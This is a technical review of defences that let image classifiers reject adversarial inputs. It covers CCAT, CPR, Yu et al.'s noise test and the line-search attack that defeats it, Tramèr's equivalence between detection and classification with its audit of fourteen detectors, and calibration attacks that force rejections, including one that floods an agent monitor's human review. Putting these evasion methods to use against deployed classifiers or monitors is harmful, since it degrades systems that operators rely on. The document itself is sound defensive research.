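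Most of the experiments thresholded $R$ alone instead of using the theorem's two-threshold system, because the false rejection rate is difficult to control with two thresholds. The gains were small. Under the 100-step attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the accepted answers was 58.2%, compared with 57.3% using the confidence of an adversarially trained network. Adding the new score to CCAT raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 53.9%.

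Pang and colleagues also tested attacks that had to both change the label and raise $R$ above its median for the training images. These needed an $L_2$ change of 3.28, compared with 0.87 for attacks that only had to change the label. The 3.28 was also more than was needed against either of the two other rejection methods they tested this way. However, a threshold at the median would reject half of the training images. A usable threshold would be much lower, so a real attacker could succeed with a smaller change.

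Chen and colleagues tested this defence with an attack that, for each wrong class $j$, maximised $\log\big(A(x')\,F_j(x')\big)$ for the altered image $x'$. At the training budget, the defence's robust error with rejection was 8.8% on MNIST, 55.2% on SVHN and 51.2% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network that rejected inputs when its ordinary confidence fell below a threshold had slightly lower errors of 8.4%, 53.9% and 50.0%. The defence that did best in their tests on SVHN and CIFAR-10 rejects an input if a small further change would alter the predicted label.

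## Rejecting inputs whose prediction changes nearby, and what rejection costs

A decision boundary is the surface where a network's predicted label changes. Researchers have used an image's distance from the nearest boundary as a rejection score. A 2019 test treats an image as suspicious if the boundary is too far away, whereas a later defence rejects images that lie too close to it.

### Stable under noise, yet easy to attack

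*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) relies on two properties of ordinary photographs. Random noise rarely changes the label, because the wrong labels occupy only small pockets around the photograph, but an attack that follows gradients finds one of those pockets within a few steps. Yu and colleagues expected an attacked image to lack at least one of these properties. If the image has only just crossed into the wrong class, random noise will often return it to the correct class. The attacker can prevent this by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, but then it takes many gradient steps to move it out.

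Their test computes three numbers for each image:

- $\Delta(x) = \sum_i |F_i(x) - F_i(x+\nu)|$ is the change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise $\nu$.
- $K_t$ is the number of gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen other class.
- $K_u$ is the number of steps needed to reach any other class.

The system rejects the image if any of the three exceeds its threshold.

To evade the test, they used a loss with four terms. One rewarded the wrong label, one kept $\Delta$ small, and the other two rewarded images whose label would change after a single gradient step. They ran six versions of this attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The budget was 0.1, large enough for the change to be visible in many images. With thresholds that rejected 20% of clean photographs, the test caught at least 49% of the attacked ones in every version,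 whereas rejecting at random would have caught 20%. When the thresholds rejected only 10% of clean photographs, that minimum fell to 26%.

Yu and colleagues concluded that an attack could satisfy one condition only by doing worse on the other, and their results seemed to support this. In one version of the attack with small steps, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of attacked images and the $K_t$ test caught 20.5%. With steps ten times as large, the noise test caught 6.6% and the $K_t$ test caught 72.4%.

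Results were worse on CIFAR-10, where the test caught as few as 37% of attacked images while rejecting 20% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues advised against using the test on this dataset, because the network tolerated only a tenth as much noise and the images probably lay further from the boundaries. The test was also slow, taking about five seconds for a clean image.

### A search along a straight line

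In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen published defences, including this one and the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues. They weakened all thirteen, although nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks.

They doubted that any search could minimise Yu's four terms together. Only the term for the wrong label had an adjustable weight, and Yu and colleagues had set it high enough that the attack nearly always changed the label. That term could easily have outweighed the other three.

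Standard projected gradient descent under the $L_\infty$ distance uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size, but Yu and colleagues' code used the gradient itself. The gradient's size can be 0.00001 or less when the network is confident, and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied. The number of steps therefore depended on the network's confidence as well as on the distance to the boundary. This affected both the attack and the defence, which used the same kind of steps to compute $K_t$ and $K_u$. It probably explains why the $K_u$ test caught no attacked images on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues had noticed that changing the labels of clean images took very many steps because the network was so confident about them, which would have forced the threshold up. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with the sign.

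Their own attack does without the combined loss. It first runs 100 ordinary steps to find an image $x'$ that the network mislabels with high confidence. It then looks at mixtures of this image and the original,

$$x_a = a\,x' + (1-a)\,x, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

all of which stay within the budget because $x'$ does. Close to $x'$, the wrong label is stable under noise but the boundary is too far away. Just past the boundary, the opposite holds. The attack tries the mixture halfway along and adjusts:

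- If the mixture passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, the attack moves towards the original.
- If it is close enough to the boundary but unstable under noise, the attack moves back towards $x'$.
- If it fails both tests, the attack generates a new $x'$ and starts again.

The attack succeeds as soon as a mixture passes both tests. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced mixtures took several minutes per image, and ten halvings locate a mixture about as precisely. With the original budget, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet, and the test detected none of the attacked images.

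The two conditions failed together because both limit roughly the same quantity, the image's distance from the decision boundary. The noise test rejects images too close to the boundary and the step tests reject images too far from it, so images within a range of distances pass. This range has to be wide because clean photographs vary a lot in all three scores. A line from the original image to a deeply mislabelled image $x'$ crosses the boundary and then passes through every distance up to that of $x'$, so it often passes through the acceptable range. Improving one score does tend to worsen the other, as Yu and colleagues said, but an attacker only has to get both scores under their thresholds.

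### Rejecting inputs near a boundary

Chen and colleagues, who had attacked CCAT separately for each wrong class, built consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which requires only a minimum distance between an input and the decision boundary. It rejects an input if the predicted label changes anywhere close to it. CPR relies on an adversarially trained network, whose boundaries tend to lie away from clean images. An attacker must then use most of the perturbation budget to reach a boundary and has little left to move far enough past it to avoid rejection. Tramèr and others had suggested such a test, but Chen and colleagues were the first to develop and evaluate it systematically.

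For each input $x$, the system works as follows:

1. It records the predicted label $\hat y$.
2. It attacks the input itself with projected gradient descent, taking a fixed number of steps that make $\hat y$ less likely while staying within a set radius of $x$.
3. It compares the label of the final point, $T(x)$, with $\hat y$. If they differ, it rejects the input. Otherwise it answers $\hat y$.

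The search has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision.

A larger radius catches more attacks but rejects more clean images. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the radius to keep the false rejection rate on 1,000 held-out images within a set limit. On MNIST the limit was 1%, which gave a radius of 0.1 with 20 steps of size 0.01. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it was 5%, which gave a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels, with ten steps of size 0.001. The training budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on the other two datasets.

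The test also rejects some ordinary mistakes, because images that the network misclassifies tend to lie near a decision boundary. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the published accuracy and rejection rates imply that CPR rejected about 5% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones. The main practical drawback is that the test is slow, since every answer needs ten or twenty gradient computations.

### Why free rejection misleads

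Robust error with rejection counts rejecting an attacked image as a success, however small the change to the image. Chen and colleagues argued that this hides a serious weakness. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, even though the classifier could have classified the sign correctly.

CCAT shows how misleading the measure can be. On MNIST, with a test budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and did far better than adversarial training. But for 99.30% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less, about five brightness levels, made CCAT reject the image. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering therefore needs to change the image very little. CCAT is this sensitive because the target confidence in its training falls quickly as the change grows.

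Chen and colleagues therefore gave each rejection a cost. A rejection loss $\ell(r)$ between 0 and 1 says how bad it is to reject an image that an attacker has changed by a distance $r$. It never increases with $r$, because a system has less excuse for rejecting an image that has barely changed. They used two forms:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = \mathbf{1}\{r \le \alpha_0\varepsilon\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

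The step loss applies the full penalty for rejecting changes up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget, and no penalty for rejecting larger ones. The ramp loss falls gradually as the change grows. At a quarter of the budget, it is 0.75 for $t=1$, 0.56 for $t=2$ and 0.32 for $t=4$.

The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks whatever hurts most, which may be an accepted wrong answer at a cost of 1 or a rejection at its own price:

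$$L^{\varepsilon}(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

Suppose an attacker can get wrong answers accepted on 40% of images and can force a rejection on another 10%. Forcing those rejections takes at least half the budget. With the ramp loss and $t=1$, each rejection has a loss of 0.5, so the total loss is $0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. With $t=2$, the total is 0.425.

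Different users will price rejections differently, so Chen and colleagues also proposed a curve that does not depend on the price. For each fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $R^{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha)$ be the share of images for which

- some change of at most $\alpha\varepsilon$ makes the system reject the image or mislabel it, or
- some change of at most $\varepsilon$ makes it accept a wrong label.

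The robustness curve plots $1 - R^{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha)$ against $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the only rejections that count as errors are those of unchanged images, which gives Tramèr's robust error with rejection. At $\alpha = 1$, every rejection counts as an error. The curve also gives the total robust loss. For the step loss, this is $R^{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha_0)$. For the ramp loss with $t=1$, it is the average of $R^{\varepsilon}(f,\alpha)$ over all values of $\alpha$, and larger values of $t$ give more weight to small changes.

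On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 72.3% at $\alpha = 0$ and 100% at both $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. The smaller change is less than half a brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store, but the larger is 1.2 levels. An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold had an error of 50.0% at $\alpha = 0$ and 50.1% at $\alpha = 0.15$.

### What a rejection band can guarantee

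The theory behind CPR compares a classifier $f^*$ that always answers with a version that rejects every input within $b\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where $b$ is between 0 and 1. Call this version $f_b$. Chen and colleagues proved, for two classes, that

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f_b,\alpha) \le R^{\varepsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+b)\,\varepsilon,\; (1-b)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

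The right-hand side is the ordinary robust error of $f^*$ at budget $\varepsilon'$. If $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the rejection band protects the system as if the attacker's budget were only $\varepsilon'$.

The proof shows that, for any image that counts as an error for $f_b$, a change of at most $\varepsilon'$ makes $f^*$ wrong. An image can count as an error in two ways.

Suppose a change of at most $\alpha\varepsilon$ makes $f_b$ reject or mislabel an image. If $f_b$ mislabels the changed image, so does $f^*$. If $f_b$ rejects the changed image, then there is a point within $b\varepsilon$ of it that $f^*$ labels differently. In that case, $f^*$ mislabels either the changed image or that point, and both are within $(\alpha+b)\varepsilon$ of the original.

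Now suppose a change of at most $\varepsilon$ produces an image $x''$ that $f_b$ accepts with a wrong label. Because $f_b$ accepted it, every point within $b\varepsilon$ of $x''$ has the same wrong label. The point $z = b\,x + (1-b)\,x''$ lies a fraction $b$ of the way from $x''$ back to the original $x$. It is within $b\varepsilon$ of $x''$, so its label is also wrong, and it is at most $(1-b)\varepsilon$ from $x$. The attacker could therefore have fooled $f^*$ with the smaller budget $(1-b)\varepsilon$.

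For example, suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels, $f^*$ labels all clean images correctly, and every image lies at least 6 levels ($3\varepsilon/4$) from the boundary. With $b = 1/4$, the band extends 2 levels on each side of the boundary. A change of less than 4 levels leaves an image more than 2 levels from the boundary, so the system answers correctly. A change of 8 levels can move an image at most 2 levels past the boundary, where the system rejects it. An attacker therefore cannot get a wrong answer accepted, and needs at least half the budget to force a rejection. Without the band, an attacker could fool $f^*$ on every image that lies between 6 and 8 levels from the boundary.

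A wider band stops more wrong answers but makes rejections easier to force. For a given $\alpha$, the bound is lowest at $b = (1-\alpha)/2$, where $\varepsilon' = (1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. If only rejections of unchanged images count, $\alpha$ is 0 and the band halves the attacker's effective budget. Tramèr had already proved this case. If every rejection counts, $\alpha$ is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any benefit. Chen and colleagues also showed that no rejection rule can beat the bound in general, because two images with different labels can be so close together that no system can get both right.

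The theorem assumes the system can measure the distance to the boundary exactly. CPR only searches for a label change with a few gradient steps, so an attacker may find a misclassified input near a boundary that this search misses.

### CPR under attacks designed for it

Chen and colleagues looked for images where the label was wrong and also survived CPR's own search. For each wrong class $j$, they maximised

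$$\log F_j(x'') + \log F_j(T(x'')).$$

There is no formula for the gradient of $T$, so they computed $T(x'')$ exactly but took gradients as if $T$ left the image unchanged. In other attacks, they tried to force rejections, either by lowering the network's confidence or by making the labels of $x'$ and $T(x')$ differ. They kept the search settings from their tests of CCAT, again added AutoAttack, and counted an image as an error if any attack succeeded.

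The table gives the robust error with rejection, in per cent, on 1,000 test images. The first budget listed for each dataset is the one used in training. Every column except the last uses ordinary adversarial training, and the last uses TRADES, the variant also included in the CCAT tests.

| Dataset and budget | No rejection | Confidence threshold | CPR | CPR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
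| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 78.1 |

The theorem explains the biggest gain, which is on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The radius of 0.1 is a quarter of that budget, so an exact test would reduce the attacker's effective budget to 0.3, the budget the network was trained against. The error should then be at most 15.3%, and it was measured at 9.6%. With TRADES, the network's error at 0.3 was 10.7%, but CPR's error at 0.4 was 13.3%, which is above the bound. Either CPR's search missed some nearby boundaries or the 10.7% underestimated the network's true error. On the colour images, the gains are modest because the radius is less than a fifth of the smaller budget and less than a tenth of the larger one.

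These errors don't include rejections of changed images. If every rejection within the training budget counts as an error, CPR's error on MNIST rises from 3.9% to at least 87.7%, compared with 15.3% for the same network without rejection. We would expect this from the theorem, because a change of 0.3 plus a radius of 0.1 reaches 0.4, and the network has a boundary within that distance of every image. But small changes rarely force a rejection, and the error is 4.3% if only rejections of changes up to 0.06 count.

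Whether CPR is an improvement on MNIST therefore depends on how heavily rejection is penalised. With the ramp loss and $t=1$, its total robust loss at the training budget was 0.295, much worse than the 0.117 for a confidence threshold. With $t=4$, which penalises rejecting larger changes only lightly, CPR did better, at 0.059 compared with 0.087. On CIFAR-10 it did better under every rejection loss tested, but counting every rejection as an error gave it an error of at least 55.6%, compared with 52.4% for the network without rejection.

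The attacks came from the researchers who designed the defence, and they relied on approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that treating a complicated step as if it did nothing can produce a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack left 57.4% of images safe with $T$ in its objective and 57.5% without it. The small difference could mean that CPR's search rarely rejects a confident wrong answer, or that the approximate gradients gave the attacker little useful information.

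### Attacks that aim for a rejection

An attacker can stop a system from answering without causing a wrong label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, developed attacks that lower a network's confidence while leaving its label unchanged. One version needs only the network's output probabilities. It tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that shrink the gap between the predicted class's probability and the next highest, as long as the predicted class stays ahead.

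On German traffic signs, this attack reduced a 97%-accurate network's average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59, using a median of 103 queries per image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced average confidence from 0.92 to 0.47, using a median of 43 queries. The network's accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

Forcing a rejection is also easier than making the network overconfident. When the network's confidence on traffic signs was about 0.9, lowering it by a tenth took a median of 8 queries, and raising it by a tenth took 63.

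*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network correctly labelled a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.03 left the label correct but lowered the confidence to 2.3%.

Standard detectors are worse at spotting these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis and local dimensionality detectors on the traffic signs. Their AUCs were 96% and 86% against the usual version of the attack, which changes the label, but 84% and 71% against the version that only lowers confidence. Better detection would warn the operator but would not restore the service, because a system that rejects every detected attack gives this attacker the result they want.

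Obadinma and colleagues also proposed a defence that rescales low confidences into a higher, narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate network's answers are mostly right. This may make the reported confidence more realistic, but it is unlikely to help a system with a rejection threshold. If the threshold stays the same, the system will accept more wrong answers. If the defender raises it to match the new scale, the system will reject much the same inputs as before.

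Many systems send rejected cases to people. In *JevBreak* (2026), attacks that failed to change a model's decision still lowered its confidence below a review threshold of 0.85 for between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted, enough to overwhelm the reviewers. In *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance refers a case to human planners when the sensor readings look unfamiliar. An attacker who could alter the readings forced the monitor to refer 96.1% of cases, so the planners had to do almost all of the agent's work even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

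Chow's rule gives a rough estimate of the harm. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, rejecting 96.1% of cases is as bad as getting nearly one in ten wrong. The real harm is probably greater, because Chow's rule assumes that every rejection is equally bad, but reviewers with a long backlog take longer over each case and may miss urgent ones.

An attack on this scale is at least easy to notice. *ConfGuard* points out that operators know how often the monitor normally passes cases on, so a much higher rate across all the machines is evidence of an attack. The overall rate would not reveal an attacker who needs only one rejection at the right moment, such as at a single road sign, because one extra rejection barely changes it.

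## An audit of fourteen detectors: is detection easier than classification?

Designers often choose rejection because refusing an attacked image looks easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr tested that intuition with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers, and its designers report 90% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255. Defence B may reject, and its designers report 90% at 8 levels, counting a rejected attack as a success. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time is ignored, though B's sounds less remarkable. Most researchers would doubt A's claim immediately, because the best classifier at the time reached only about 79% at 4 levels.

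### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let $f$ be a system that may return $\bot$, and suppose its robust error with rejection at budget $\varepsilon$ is $\beta$. Tramèr's theorem constructs a classifier $g$ that always answers, and whose error under attack at budget $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$. For any input $\hat x$, attacked or not, $g$ works as follows:

1. It runs $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ answers, $g$ gives the same answer.
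2. If $f$ rejects, $g$ searches all the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and gives $f$'s label for that input.
3. If there is no such input, $g$ guesses at random.

To prove the theorem, take a test image $x$ with true label $y$ on which $f$ is robust. By definition, $f$ labels $x$ itself as $y$, and for every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ it either answers $y$ or rejects. An attacker now moves $x$ to $\hat x$, a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $f$ answers on $\hat x$, the answer is $y$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$, but

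$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon,$$

so $f$ labels $x'$ as $y$ too. The classifier $g$ is therefore right under attack wherever $f$ is robust. On clean images it repeats every answer that $f$ gives, so it is at least as accurate as $f$.

The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two of the bits, the receiver can detect the error because the message is invalid. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if two flips turn it into 011, the nearest is 111. In Tramèr's theorem, the clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the search for an accepted input corresponds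 to the correction.

The search makes $g$ far too slow to use. In a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can move up to 4 levels in either direction, which gives $9^{3072}$ candidates. A gradient-based search would be faster, but with a deep network it may miss an accepted input.

Tramèr argued that the theorem still matters, because $g$ needs no more training data than $f$, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved for one artificial task that robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the remaining errors are on new images. If extra computing power alone does not produce robust classifiers, a detector that implies an unusually robust but slow classifier deserves as much suspicion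 as a direct claim to have built such a classifier.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The construction uses the rejection band of Chen, Raghuram and colleagues at its widest useful setting, $b = 1/2$. With an exact search, it works for any number of classes. The proof again uses a point between the original image and the attacked one, this time exactly halfway.

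Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof works only if that halfway point exists. It always does under the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ distances. Under $L_0$, two images that differ in a single pixel have no point halfway between them.

This detector also rejects every clean image that lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. A classifier with 79% accuracy at 4 levels gives a detector with 79% accuracy both at 8 levels and on clean images. Usable detectors still do worse. The best version of consistent prediction-based rejection reached 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, though with a different network.

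The theorem also extends several negative results from classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues showed that for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high error under attack at some budget $\varepsilon$. Any equally accurate detector must then have at least that error at $2\varepsilon$, since a detector with a lower error would yield a classifier whose error is also too low. (The paper gives the detector's budget as $\varepsilon/2$, which appears to be a slip.) The same reasoning applies to Schmidt's result about training data, and to the finding that increasing robustness against one kind of change can reduce robustness against another.

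### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Few of their designers had reported robust error with rejection, but many gave the share of clean images that the detector flagged and the share of attacks that it missed. From these figures Tramèr calculated a lower bound on the accuracy that each set of results implied:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\ge\; 100\% - \text{false positives} - \text{false negatives} - \text{clean error}$$

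Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021. Their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector flagged up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks with an $L_2$ length of up to 4. These error rates add up to at most 44%, so the implied accuracy is at least 56%. It would be higher if some images are counted under more than one error, as is probably the case. By the theorem, the detector implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

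The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table gives ten of the results, starting with the largest gap. It includes a detector by Miller and colleagues and several that other researchers later attacked.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy (at least) | Best classifier at half the budget |
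|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Li (deep Bayes) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Ma (local dimensionality) | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Lee (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Grosse | MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Yu | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
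| Roth | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the twelve as far beyond the best classifiers. That is fair for most of them, but the results of Feinman, Grosse and Yu exceed the best classifier by only 7, 4 and 2 percentage points. The true gaps may be larger because the bound is pessimistic, but these three results would not have looked suspicious on their own.

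Another of Raghuram's results, on MNIST, cannot hold against every attack. The published rates implied an accuracy of at least 74% at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could usually replace a 4 with an unaltered image of a 9, which no detector could tell from a clean input.

The figures were inflated mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, which did not take the detector into account. Tramèr treated each result as an estimate of worst-case performance. Some designers may have intended a narrower claim, since catching 95% of the inputs from one attack does not show how well a detector will do against another. The audit therefore shows that the published tests were too weak to support a general claim of robustness, whether or not the designers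 made one.

Other researchers' attacks on the same detectors support this reading. They defeated the detectors of Grosse and Yu, as well as the Mahalanobis detector, which failed at less than half the budget in the table.

Classifiers have improved since the audit. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists one with 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels under AutoAttack, so the current record is at least that high. But the Mahalanobis and deep Bayes results would still look suspicious, because they imply classifiers with about 80% accuracy at 10 and 13 levels. The listed classifier's accuracy at those larger budgets can't exceed its 71.1% at 8 levels.

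### Detectors that come with a proof

The reported accuracy of a certified defence counts only the images for which its proof succeeds, so a stronger attack cannot lower it. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10:

| Budget for the detector | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half that budget |
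|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector withstood about twice the change for almost the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts. Two pairs of numbers are not much evidence, and Tramèr warned that the theorem is less informative here, because anyone with unlimited computing power could certify any classifier by checking every point within the perturbation budget. Still, the agreement is close, and these figures do not depend on how well anyone searched for attacks.

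Certification also removes the need for the impossible search. A certified classifier can check all the inputs within 4 levels at once, so a detector can run that check on each input and reject any for which the proof fails. With this detector, Zhang's classifier would have a certified accuracy of 39% at 8 levels, but it would answer correctly on only 39% of clean images.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

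The theorem's most doubtful feature is that it ignores computing time. Garg, Bubeck and their colleagues had constructed artificial data for which a robust classifier exists but learning one takes an infeasible amount of computation, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Tramèr's theorem does not extend these results to detectors, because the classifier it derives from a detector is slow. Such data could therefore have a fast detector but no fast classifier. Tramèr doubted that photographs are like this, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be able to do it.

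The slow Robust Diffusion Classifier of Chen, Dong and colleagues gives some evidence that extra computation helps. The classifier beat adversarial training by about five points at 8 levels, and its repair step resembles Tramèr's search for an accepted neighbour. If that lead holds up under independent attacks, slow methods can improve robustness somewhat, but five points is small next to the gaps of 20 to 46 points at the top of the audit.

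The proof also needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that two steps never take you farther than the sum of their lengths. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one patch however they like. Researchers usually measure the attack by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not satisfy the inequality. Suppose the attacker puts a small patch in the top left corner, and the search in Tramèr's construction then changes another small patch in the bottom right. The smallest single patch that covers both changes is nearly the whole image. A detector's robustness against small patches does not extend to such an image, so the proof fails at the step that adds the two distances.

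In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) found a setting where being able to reject inputs makes a provable difference. A slight change to the pixels can move a network's internal features a long way. Their attacker can move these features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace, such as a line.

A classifier that must always assign a label cannot withstand this attacker. If the attacker moves very far in a random direction, the possible endpoints are nearly the same whichever image they start from. The classifier assigns at least one class to no more than half of those endpoints, so an attacker who starts from an image of that class will get a wrong label about half the time or more.

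A system that can reject inputs does much better if it accepts only those whose features lie within some radius $r$ of a training example. In $n$ dimensions, a random line has at most a $(r/D)^{n-1}$ chance of passing within $r$ of a given point at distance $D$. With ten dimensions and $D = 10r$, this bound is one in a billion. Even if the other classes have 50,000 training examples, all at least that far away, an attacker who moves along a random line has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of coming within $r$ of any of them.

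This does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, which halves the limit on how far an attacker can move, because here the attacker has no limit. But the result requires the classes to be well separated in feature space, and the attacker can still force a rejection whenever they like. The randomness is the assumption most open to question, since an attacker who knows the network's gradients can choose which way to push the features.

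Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means giving a correct answer despite the attack. They assumed that the attacker and the defender both have limited resources, and they too found the two kinds of defence equivalent for classification. The equivalence fails for systems that generate text or other content, where one input has many acceptable outputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed two generative tasks in which the defender can mitigate attacks but cannot detect them.

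### Auditing the detectors of 2026

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports enough figures for the same calculation. Its system leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Training attacks both networks together to find images that the classifier mislabels and for which the verifier no longer gives the true label. The verifier then learns to give these images their true labels. In use, the system rejects an input if the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer is below a threshold, which is set separately for each class to reject about 5% of clean images.

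On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 7.0% of clean images wrong and the system rejected 5.6% of them. An attack on both networks at 8 levels got 57.2% of its wrong labels accepted. The bound is therefore

$$100 - 7.0 - 5.6 - 57.2 = 30.2\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 35% for photographs of house numbers and 18% for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Even these figures may be optimistic, because each attack targeted one wrong class chosen in advance. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes and kept the best result would probably do better, as Chen, Raghuram and colleagues did against confidence-calibrated adversarial training.

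A detector with about 30% accuracy at 8 levels implies a classifier with about 30% at 4 levels, where the best classifier already had 79% in 2022. That makes the result believable, but it is uncompetitive. The adversarially trained network that Chen, Raghuram and colleagues used for comparison had 47.6% accuracy at 8 levels without rejecting any inputs.

The verifier clearly improves on older scores under the same kind of test. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each score directly on CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold accepted 99.4% of the wrong labels and a simplified Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them. Nearly all the improvement comes from training on attacks. In one comparison, the full system accepted 53.8% of wrong labels, but 99.8% without that training.

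The verifier learns to recover the true labels of attacked images, so it is an adversarially trained classifier. The detector already contains the robust classifier that it should imply by Tramèr's theorem. It also has the usual weakness of adversarial training, since the system accepted 95.6% of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 under an $L_2$ attack, which the verifier was not trained against.

A detector from the same researchers is harder to audit. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector trained on one network's internal features to work with a different network. It reports an average AUC of 87.7% against attacks that also target the detector. An AUC gives no bound, and Tramèr left out detectors with no other reported results.

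They also report that at a fixed threshold the detector judged 70.8% of images correctly. If half of those images were attacked, the false positive and false negative rates average 29.2% and add up to 58.4%. The protected classifiers got 15.0% of clean images wrong on average. Subtracting both figures from 100% leaves a bound of about 27%, again at 8 levels. This bound is an average over four attacks, so it would be lower for the worst attack on each image.

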